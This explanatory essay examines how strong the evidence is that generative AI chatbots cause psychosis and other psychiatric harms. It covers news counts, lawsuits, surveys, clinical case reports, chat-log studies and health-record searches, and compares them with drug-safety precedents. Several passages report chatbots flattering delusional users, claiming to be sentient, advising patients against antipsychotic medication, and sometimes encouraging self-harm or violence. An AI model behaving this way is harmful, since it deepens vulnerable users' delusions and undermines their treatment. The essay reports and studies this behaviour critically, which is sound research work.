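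For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), Chung and colleagues searched Google News for English and French articles about specific cases. They kept 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, which described 36 different cases. Of the 61 articles whose outcome they could classify, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital stay. Among articles about minors, 19 of 21 described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults.

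These figures count articles, so a death that five outlets covered counts five times. The abstract nonetheless presents the 61 articles as cases. The age difference doesn't show that chatbots are deadlier for teenagers, because parents have good reasons to keep the story private if their child recovers but may want to warn others or sue if their child dies.

People with no known psychiatric history also make better news stories, because the chatbot then looks like the only explanation. Chung's team found an explicit history in just 12 of the 71 articles and a denial of any history in eight. Most of the rest did not mention whether the person had a history. A reader who assumed that those people had been well would greatly overestimate how many were. Torous warned in Harvard Gazette that press accounts may leave out a family history of delusions or schizophrenia. Only four of the 71 articles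 explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation. One of the 71 relied on police or medical records, while 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots.

A news story can accurately say that someone had no previous psychosis and still leave out a history of drug use or other psychiatric diagnoses. The Observer reported that Jim had never been psychotic or manic, but also that he had smoked cannabis from the age of 13, was briefly addicted to heroin in his twenties, and was later diagnosed with ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder. A shorter article might have said only that he had never had a psychotic episode.

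People with a serious illness can still make the news if the outcome is extreme. Transformer's roundup of press cases includes a 35-year-old Florida man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who came to believe that OpenAI had killed "Juliet", a chatbot persona he loved. Police shot him dead after he allegedly charged at them with a knife. Reporters will rarely cover patients with the same diagnoses who only sleep badly and argue with a chatbot about their medication.

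Selection may also affect what researchers conclude about symptoms. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, describe about 15 cases from the press and published case reports. They identify three recurring kinds of delusion: spiritual or messianic revelations, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic attachment to one.

The lack of hallucinations and disordered thought in the team's 17 press cases could be a real difference from schizophrenia, or it could result from the kind of evidence available. A chat log records beliefs in detail but shows a hallucination only if the user mentions it. People whose thoughts are badly disordered are also less likely to hold a coherent conversation for weeks or to give an interview afterwards. Some press cases do include hallucinations. Jim, for example, told The Observer that he had seen lines of code running in front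 of his eyes while walking his dogs.

Public reports are also weak evidence that long conversations raise the risk. Torous lists long conversations as a risk factor, along with believing that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps speaking to it aloud, and says these features often appear in public reports of harm. But relatives and reporters are unlikely to blame a chatbot that someone used for ten minutes. Published cases would therefore typically involve thousands of messages even if conversation length had no effect on risk.

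Some collections list harms without counting patients. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ramos, lists harms found in academic databases and the news, but mixes real users with tests. In one test, a psychiatrist posed as a desperate 14-year-old boy, and several chatbots urged him to kill himself. This is evidence that the product is dangerous, but it isn't a case of harm because no real user was involved.

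The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on news articles. The OECD's page *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) classifies one article as an incident because it links chatbots to hospital stays and suicides, but classifies another only as background because it describes no concrete event. The classification depends on how much detail each journalist included.

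Cases collected from the press also reappear in the medical literature. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a later review, includes all 36 of Chung's press cases as a single entry, "Case 13", in its table of cases. Anyone who adds up the cases in such reviews risks counting the same newspaper stories twice.

### Lawsuits, complaints and publicity

Many of the published cases come from lawsuits. Chung's team recorded information about legal action for 45 articles, 42 of which mentioned a lawsuit. Reporters can get a family's name, a chronology and often a chat transcript from a court filing. The Observer found at least 26 lawsuits and other public cases that blame a death or severe mental illness on chatbots from OpenAI, Google or Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to fictional characters.

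Lawyers look for cases with serious harm, a company to sue and evidence that connects the two, so they are less likely to represent someone who recovers after a frightening fortnight. A complaint also presents only the plaintiff's side. OpenAI has argued that the suit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context. A trial could make the full record public, but several of the other suits have already settled.

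Complaints to regulators require less evidence. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. In one, a mother wrote that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often this happens, because few families would think of reporting a psychotic episode to a consumer protection agency.

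Many of the people in lawsuits, news stories and research come through one support group, the Human Line Project. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025) describes how Etienne Brisson founded it after a relative's breakdown. Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had posted about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. The group now searches forums for cases and puts people in touch with lawyers, reporters and academics.

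Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced that he had found an equation that could bring down the financial system, answered one of these questionnaires. He then sued OpenAI and became the group's first employee. The Observer gives the group's 376 self-reported cases alongside its own 26, but adding the two figures could count some people twice. Research samples can overlap with the group's cases too. *AI chatbots often encourage delusions and self-harm, study finds* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the group referred 12 of the 19 people in a Stanford study of chat logs.

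The group had documented more than 240 cases by late November 2025 and had helped 357 people by mid-March 2026. If those totals measure the same thing, it found about seven new cases a week both before and after November. That pace may reflect how many posts and questionnaires its volunteers can handle, and is weak evidence about whether breakdowns were becoming more common.

Publicity raises several of the chances in the formula. A family that has read about "AI psychosis" is more likely to look at a relative's chat history, and one that has seen others speak out may be less ashamed to speak out too. Suppose news coverage doubles the chance of attribution from 10% to 20% and raises willingness to speak from 20% to 30%. The number of stories would rise from 213 to 638, even if no more people were ill. Drug safety specialists call this effect "stimulated reporting", and they often see it when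 reports of a side effect surge after a warning or a lawsuit.

Experts also attract reports. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who proposed the hypothesis in 2023, had received many emails from chatbot users, relatives and journalists by August 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Chatbot psychosis*. People who wanted to report a case had a reason to write to him rather than to another psychiatrist.

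Publicity can also lead people to use the term "AI psychosis" too broadly. Torous complains that people now apply it to any case involving AI. A man whose schizophrenia was developing before he used ChatGPT may then count as a chatbot case merely because he talked about the chatbot.

### What "15% of psychologists" means

Researchers can avoid some of these problems in surveys by choosing whom to ask. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports a survey of 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. In the same group, 68% said patients felt supported or validated by a chatbot, and 41% said patients used one to reinforce healthy coping skills.

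The APA drew a random sample from its membership database and state licensing boards' lists, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). But only 6.3% of the psychologists completed the survey. (The APA's release mentions more than 22,000 invitations and epocrates more than 19,700; only the lower figure matches the 6.3%.) About 77% of respondents had patients who used AI, so the 15% represents at most about 143 psychologists. If nobody who didn't complete the survey had seen such a patient, the true share among those invited would be below 1%. That is unlikely, but we can't tell from the survey how much higher the true share is.

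Even a perfect response rate would not turn 15% of psychologists into 15% of patients. A psychologist with one affected patient counts the same as a psychologist with ten, and one with many chatbot-using patients has more chances to see a case. If each psychologist has n patients who talk regularly to chatbots, and each patient independently has a chance p of developing these problems, the share of psychologists with at least one case is

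share = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A share of 15% implies that p is 3.2% if each psychologist has five chatbot-using patients, but only 0.3% if each has 50. The share will also rise as chatbots become more popular, even if they become no more dangerous. If p stays at 1% while the number of chatbot-using patients per psychologist grows from 10 to 40, the share will rise from 10% to 33%. Someone comparing two annual surveys could wrongly conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

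The survey's result is also hard to interpret because it combines delusions with "distorted thinking", a term therapists use for common habits such as assuming the worst, which accompany depression and anxiety and are far from psychosis. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI as a second therapist* shortened the survey's phrase to "delusional thinking", which makes the finding sound more severe, though the article does point out that the survey covers only people already in therapy. Becker's incorrectly described OpenAI's weekly estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania as monthly.

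The APA also found that 97% of psychologists think chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs. This is their opinion about what could happen, and many of them may never have seen a case.

A smaller survey is hard to interpret because its published summary doesn't match the wording of its questionnaire. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* summarises 97 submissions from early 2026. On the questionnaire, 31 of the 93 respondents who answered the question said they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms chatbots had influenced. The published summary describes this third as having encountered someone who used AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague. Using a chatbot for support doesn't imply having symptoms that it influenced, and if colleagues' patients count, several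 respondents could be reporting the same person. Most respondents (62%) considered the term "AI psychosis" misleading but the phenomenon concerning, and 9% thought it overblown.

### What the press saw first

In defense of the press reports, journalists noticed the pattern before health systems did. Stories about delusional ChatGPT users were circulating by May 2025. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a clinical case report of new-onset psychosis published late that year, begins with the growing number of anecdotal reports in the media. Doctors often learn of rare harms through scattered stories, and hospital records contain nothing about chatbots unless someone asks. Well into 2026, *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* (Carroll) described a paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* that urged therapists to ask patients about their AI use.

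Many real cases must also be missing. People who still believe their chatbot is divine don't think they are ill, and have no reason to complain about it. Others recover and are too ashamed to tell even their doctor. Jim suspected the chatbot while he was ill, but his family and doctors couldn't make sense of his attempts to explain this. Chung's search covered only English and French. The shortage of documented cases in hospitals is therefore weak evidence that few exist.

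A press count can be too low as well as too high. If chatbots caused 5,000 additional first episodes a year and one in 1,000 of them reached the news, there would be five stories on top of the 213 expected by coincidence. Chance would move that total by up to 29 in either direction in most years, so newspaper readers would not notice the five extra stories.

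## Case reports, collected testimony and chat logs

Clinicians' case reports can include much of the information missing from newspaper stories, such as the patient's psychiatric history, sleep, drug use and response to treatment. A few clinicians have also had access to the chat log. The two most detailed reports describe patients whose chatbot encouraged their delusions, but both patients also had other likely reasons to become psychotic when they did.

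### The woman who looked for her brother

Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who had depression, anxiety and ADHD. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had never been psychotic or manic. (She is probably also the healthcare professional in the New York Times inquiry, since the details match. Anyone who adds the two sources together would count her twice.)

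Ms. A began using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it about everyday matters and whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. It replied that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated, talked fast and believed ChatGPT was testing her.

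Doctors withheld the methylphenidate, reduced the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both her earlier medicines. She returned to ChatGPT, named it Alfred and talked to it at length, although it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back to hospital, restarted the antipsychotic and left after three days.

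In drug safety, a reaction that disappears when a patient stops a drug and returns when they restart it is some of the best evidence a single case can provide that the drug is the cause. Ms. A's illness disappeared when she stopped using ChatGPT and returned when she resumed, but four other things changed at the same times.

| | Before the first episode | During recovery | Before the second episode |
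|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Overnight use of GPT-4o | No use reported | Extensive use of GPT-5 |
| Sleep | Very little | Sleep medication as needed | Little, because of air travel |
| Methylphenidate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Venlafaxine | Yes | Reduced dose | Yes |
| Antipsychotic | No | Yes | No |

Nobody can separate these influences in one patient. They also overlap, because she spent one of her sleepless nights talking to the chatbot.

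Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests that its role may have been coincidental. They conclude from the log of the first episode that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role". The log supports this account of how the belief grew, but it does not show that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. She described herself as prone to magical thinking, and her doctors favoured a diagnosis of brief psychotic disorder or mania fuelled by lack of sleep, both of which occur without chatbots.

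### The man whose chatbot argued against his doctors

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, liquid psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked intensely to GPT-4o for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He also had gambling debts and stress at work, and was still grieving for a parent. After a week, his partner and a friend went with him to an emergency department.

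The transcript he gave his doctors starts after he took the drugs and ends while he was waiting to be detained in hospital. The chatbot sensibly told him to sleep, not to quit his job without a plan and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But most of its replies encouraged him. One read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". When he asked why he was in hospital, it wrote that his "inner awakening" could look like mania from the outside. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

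Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he accepted olanzapine, and staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. His sleep returned to normal over two weeks and his grandiose ideas faded. He went home with the restriction still in place, but at the start of a later six-week stay in a private hospital he had hypomania (a milder form of mania) and again had little insight into his illness. He stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice and recovered over the following weeks. Afterwards he stayed off psychedelics and used chatbots less.

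He might have refused the drug in the emergency department even without ChatGPT's advice. People with mania often reject medication, and he later refused the same drug when no chatbot was known to be advising him. The transcript is still direct evidence that ChatGPT gave a manic patient dangerous advice, and he says the advice influenced him. After recovering, he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he see a doctor.

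Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The drug use came before the recorded conversation, which supports their view.

### Other published cases

In some cases the illness came before the heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. During the first weeks of treatment he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. His team switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him cut back on the chatbot, and his delusions weakened over about three months. Because the two changes were made together, the case doesn't show how much each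 contributed to the improvement.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, sometimes for five hours a night. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She then developed mania, stopped sleeping entirely and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had a family history of mood disorder, had drunk highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a viral illness. Her mania resolved within three weeks of treatment, but she became depressed about two months after it began, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The chatbot may have brought forward a first episode that would have happened anyway, or it may only have supplied some of the episode's content.

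The review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists further patients, including three autistic people, one of whom died by suicide. Another was a 41-year-old man with a history of drug-induced psychosis who became paranoid after working long hours with AI tools and sleeping little. The review covers 35 publications, including opinion articles and a survey of 1,004 Chinese students, but describes them as 35 clinical cases.

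One case in that review has much stronger evidence of cause than the others. A 60-year-old man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. Bromide poisoning is an established cause of psychosis, so doctors did not need a comparison group to explain his illness. But because the bromide caused it, his case is weak evidence about whether conversation alone can cause psychosis.

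### 185 accounts from users and relatives

The Human Line Project, the support group, collected many more accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Hamilton Morrin's team analysed them in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. They started with 237 responses and discarded duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. A pair of clinicians coded each account, and a third rater settled disagreements.

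The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). Of these people, 58 had grandiose beliefs, 35 had persecutory beliefs and 47 believed that the AI was conscious. The chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of the 102 cases. Only six of the 185 accounts clearly described hallucinations. Thirty-nine accounts mentioned a hospital admission, and four relatives or friends described a death by suicide.

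The study reports previous mental illness in 32.4% of accounts and a previous psychotic disorder in 5.9%. These combined figures are minimums because the form for relatives and friends had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among people who wrote about themselves, 54.7% reported a previous psychiatric diagnosis and 8.4% a psychotic disorder.

The raters also judged that 44.9% of the accounts described the onset of a new mental illness. This figure would matter a great deal for estimating excess cases if it were reliable, but the two raters often disagreed about which accounts qualified. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.35, compared with 0.52 for delusions.

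The wording of the forms may have affected other results. Relatives and friends had to say whether the person thought the AI was conscious, alive or a real person. Raters found this belief in 41 of the 90 accounts from relatives and friends, but in only 16 of the 95 first-hand accounts. Users' lack of insight may also explain some of the gap.

In most of the 86 accounts that give a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. These changes may have contributed, but the form opened in August 2025, just after the first wave of news stories. People who had recently fallen ill were probably more likely to find it than people who had recovered a year earlier, so the accounts could have clustered in these months even if the number of breakdowns had been steady.

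### The chat logs of 19 users

People's recollections leave out much of what a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the conversations themselves, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. The researchers found participants through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project. They left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often heavy users become delusional.

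The researchers first read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for behaviour such as "the user endorses a delusion" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it for context. Human raters judged 560 of the messages to check the results. Gemini missed few cases but flagged many false ones. In the half of these messages that the team had picked at random, Gemini found the behaviour being checked in 49, and the majority of human raters found it in 25. The percentages for some codes may therefore be much too high.

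Gemini classified 15.5% of users' messages as expressing delusional thinking. It classified 21.2% of chatbots' messages as implying that the chatbot was sentient, and 37.5% as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. But one participant wrote or received 31% of all the messages in the study, and two participants together account for 48%.

The results for suicidal and violent messages are more reliable, because two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as either. They confirmed 69 messages with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 10%. They also confirmed 82 messages with violent thoughts about other people. The chatbot encouraged violence after a third of these, according to the paper's introduction and chart, though one passage gives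 17%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already infatuated would talk longer anyway. The study has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. Such a group would help because their chatbots may have flattered them just as much.

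The logs can also show the order of events. One participant started with screenplays and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing. Another asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. These logs show that delusional conversations can grow out of ordinary ones, but not whether the illness had already begun.

### Who influenced whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to test whether the chatbot influenced the user or merely echoed them. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. For a user's message it has the form

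log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁C + β₂U

Here α is the user's baseline, C is a running total of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and U is a running total of the user's own. Older messages count for less in both totals. The weights β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly each total affects the prediction. A second equation predicts the chatbot's messages in the same way.

The model fitted the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. Users' influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, losing half its strength in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long, and on average it raised the odds of a delusional message by a factor of about 1.5. The chatbot's earlier messages influenced its later ones most of all. Once it had endorsed a delusion, the odds that it would do so again roughly tripled.

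This is evidence for a feedback loop, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that prediction doesn't prove cause. They used statistics because an experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical. Errors in coding the messages could also make it look as if the chatbot influenced the user. For example, a user might hint at a delusion that the software misses. If the chatbot responds to the hint with an openly delusional message and the user then states the belief outright, the chatbot's reply would appear in the model to have led to the user's statement, although the user already held the belief. Such errors are common enough to matter, since the software missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional.

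Researchers can use chat logs to experiment on chatbots' responses. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test that replays parts of 18 users' transcripts to newer chatbots and checks how they respond. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours linked with delusional spirals. Such tests can show which models are most likely to encourage a delusional user, but not how many users would become ill as a result.

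### From cases to causes

Together, the cases and logs clearly show that chatbots have encouraged delusional people, sometimes for months, and have advised some against treatment. They also make it plausible that this encouragement strengthened the delusions, but none shows what would have happened to similar people without a chatbot.

Doctors have often had to act on case reports before anyone had compared the patients with similar people who were not exposed. Such reports raised alarms about a flu vaccine and a drug for quitting smoking, and the later evidence turned out very differently in the two cases.

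### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

Finland began vaccinating people against swine flu with Pandemrix in October 2009. In 2010, doctors noticed an unusual number of children with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes severe daytime sleepiness and often sudden muscle weakness. *Increased Incidence and Clinical Picture of Childhood Narcolepsy* describes 54 new patients under 17, 50 of whom had received Pandemrix in the eight months before their symptoms began.

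Fifty of the 54 patients had been vaccinated, but about 75% of Finnish children had received the vaccine, so around 40 of the patients would have been vaccinated even if it were harmless. The stronger evidence in this clinical series was that incidence had risen 17-fold compared with earlier years.

Nohynek, Jokinen and colleagues (2012), in *AS03 Adjuvanted AH1N1 Vaccine Associated with an Abrupt Increase in the Incidence*, then studied all 915,854 children born in Finland between 1991 and 2005. They linked each child's vaccination record to hospital diagnoses, and specialists checked every patient's medical notes. The incidence of narcolepsy was 9.0 per 100,000 person-years after vaccination and 0.7 without it, or about 12.7 times as high (confidence interval 6.1 to 30.8). The vaccine led to roughly one additional case for every 16,000 vaccinated children.

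To limit the effect of publicity, the team ended their main analysis on 15 August 2010, the day before Swedish authorities drew public attention to the possible link. They dated each illness by the first recorded visit to a health professional about sleepiness, because the news might have changed parents' memories. Publicity still affected the records, and the average time from referral to diagnosis fell from 122 days to 42 after the announcement. But doctors had referred 33 of the children to specialists before the announcement.

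Nohynek and colleagues also considered whether the flu itself was responsible, but incidence did not rise among unvaccinated children after the epidemic. Later blood tests, reported in *No Serological Evidence of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Virus Infection*, did not support that explanation either. Nohynek's team could not rule out that the vaccine had accelerated a disease process already under way.

Researchers elsewhere confirmed the link. *Reassessment of the risk of narcolepsy in children in England* reports that the first English study found a 14-fold increase among vaccinated people under 19. An overview of systematic reviews, *Safety of Influenza A H1N1pdm09 Vaccines*, found a 5- to 14-fold increase among young people, but no increase after Arepanrix, a vaccine with the same immune-boosting ingredient. Similar products can therefore carry different risks, and this could also be true of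 chatbots.

Doctors noticed the Pandemrix cases partly because childhood narcolepsy is rare. One extra case per 16,000 people, or about 6 per 100,000, would raise the Finnish baseline for narcolepsy almost ninefold over a year. The same number of extra first episodes of psychosis would raise the average rate of 26.6 per 100,000 by just under a quarter, which few clinics would notice.

### Varenicline and the EAGLES trial

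Varenicline, a stop-smoking drug, went on sale in the United States in 2006. Reports of suicidal behaviour followed, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued advisories in November 2007 and May 2008 (*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*). By September 2010, the FDA's database held 9,575 serious US reports of all kinds for varenicline, according to *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments* (Moore, Furberg and colleagues, 2011). Both varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, carried the FDA's most prominent type of warning.

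The reports were hard to interpret because people with psychiatric disorders smoke more than others, and nicotine withdrawal can cause anxiety and low mood. The FDA required the manufacturers to run a large trial, EAGLES. *Neuropsychiatric safety and efficacy of varenicline, bupropion, and nicotine patch in smokers* (Anthenelli, Benowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the smokers nor the staff knew who was taking what. Interviewers asked everyone about the same list of symptoms, including delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. The table shows how many people had a moderate or severe psychiatric reaction.

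| Smokers | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a psychiatric disorder | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| With a psychiatric disorder | 6.5% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

Among smokers without a psychiatric disorder, those on varenicline had fewer reactions than those on placebo. The placebo rate of 2.4% also helps to explain the alarm, because at that rate a million people taking a dummy pill would have 24,000 such reactions, and their doctors could easily have blamed the pill.

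The trial left more doubt about smokers with a psychiatric disorder. In this group, the rate with varenicline was 1.6 percentage points higher than with placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.4 points lower to 3.6 higher. Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events from varenicline*, reanalysed the data to compare the hypothesis of no added risk with that of a 75% increase. The results for smokers without a disorder were about 12 times as likely if there was no added risk as if there was a 75% increase. For smokers with a disorder, they were only about twice as likely, which is too little evidence to settle the question. The trial also excluded people whose condition was unstable or who seemed at high risk of suicide.

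Trials like this are also too small to detect very rare harms, as *Varenicline and Risk of Self-Harm* notes for suicide. In EAGLES, 2,016 people took varenicline. If the drug had caused a serious illness in one person in 16,000, as Pandemrix did, the expected number of extra cases in the trial would have been 0.13.

Reports of chatbot-linked psychosis are more like the varenicline reports than the narcolepsy reports. In both cases, the illness is fairly common without the suspected cause, and people already at risk may be more likely to seek out the product. But a trial like EAGLES that randomly assigned people to use or avoid chatbots for a year would need nearly 90,000 people in each group to reliably detect even a doubling of first-episode psychosis.

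## Searches of hospital records in Denmark and Tennessee

Nobody is likely to run a trial of that size soon, but psychiatric staff already record much of what their patients tell them. Two teams, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, have searched such notes for mentions of chatbots. Unlike journalists, they started from everyone a health service had treated, so they could find patients whose stories would never make the news. But they could find a patient only if someone had mentioned a chatbot during an appointment and staff had recorded it.

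### How to search millions of notes

An electronic health record contains coded entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and notes written in ordinary prose. The codes don't cover chatbot use, so researchers have to search the notes. A computer picks out every note that contains certain keywords, and people read those notes to decide what happened.

A short list of keywords misses cases, while a broad one returns many irrelevant notes. The Danish team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, such as "chatboot" and "ChatGBT", which they got by asking ChatGPT. Their search would still miss a note that mentioned only Gemini or Replika. The Tennessee keywords included "ChatGPT" and "AI", according to the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. "AI" covers more products, but in medical notes it can also stand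 for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. Neither search would be likely to find a patient whose notes say only that he "talks to his phone all night".

The readers then have to judge whether the chatbot did any harm, often from a sentence or two. Research teams usually have two people read the same notes and report how often they agree. This percentage can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. In a German study of psychotherapy patients, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, report that two coders agreed 97.4% of the time about which themes appeared in patients' comments. But their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. The formula is

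kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.67 means the coders would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance, probably because most themes were absent from most comments.

The Tennessee raters agreed on 86.1% of their decisions about whether a patient's chatbot use had worsened the psychosis, and on 83.3% of those about the chatbot's role. If each rater used the categories about as often as they appear in the final results, chance agreement would be 35% for the first decision and 47% for the second. The kappas would then be about 0.79 and 0.68, which is respectable. However, the raters could agree and both be wrong, because if a doctor mistakenly wrote that ChatGPT had made a patient more paranoid, both would probably accept it.

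### The Danish search

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had proposed the chatbot hypothesis in 2023, searched the records of the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region. They published their results as a preprint, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, in November 2025 and later in a psychiatric journal. The service provides inpatient, outpatient and emergency care in a region of about 1.4 million people. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the service's staff wrote more than ten million notes about nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025.

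The keywords appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The most common problem was worsened delusions, which affected 11 patients. Six patients had suicidal thoughts that a chatbot seemed to worsen, or had asked one about ways to injure themselves. Five patients with eating disorders used chatbots to fixate on calories. A few others had worsened mania, or used chatbots compulsively to relieve the intrusive thoughts of obsessive-compulsive disorder.

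"Potentially harmful" is a low threshold, because a patient who asked a chatbot about methods of self-injury could meet it even if the answer didn't change what the patient did. The researchers acknowledge that the patients whose delusions worsened might also have deteriorated without a chatbot.

The notes also described use that seemed constructive. The researchers counted 32 patients who used chatbots for information about their symptoms, informal talk therapy or company when they were lonely, and another 20 who used them for practical tasks. At least 36 of the 126 patients were in neither of these groups nor among the 38 with possible harm.

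Psychiatric notes probably record harmful chatbot use more often than ordinary use, so 38 out of 126 (30%) is not an estimate of how often chatbots harm the patients who use them. A patient who plans meals with ChatGPT has little reason to tell a psychiatrist, and the psychiatrist has little reason to write it down, whereas a patient who says ChatGPT has confirmed a conspiracy against him will probably get a sentence in the notes. Patients who find chatbots helpful may also be missing in large numbers, so the 38 and the 32 cannot be used to weigh harm against benefit.

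Notes describing possible harm became more frequent during the study. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of this increase to greater awareness among staff. He expects that many more cases went undetected and argues that "we now know enough to say" that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. Psychiatrists can reasonably advise caution on this basis, since a patient with delusions loses little by using a chatbot less. But the study doesn't measure the size of the risk, because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used chatbots without getting worse.

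### The Tennessee search

Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville published the larger study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, in October 2026. Clinicians there searched the records after seeing more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

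The team searched notes from 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, to 15 April 2026. The medical center had provided mental health care to 215,712 patients in that time. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, which included bipolar disorder or severe depression with psychotic symptoms. Two raters then read the notes, discarded accidental matches and were left with 73 patients. They divided them into three groups:

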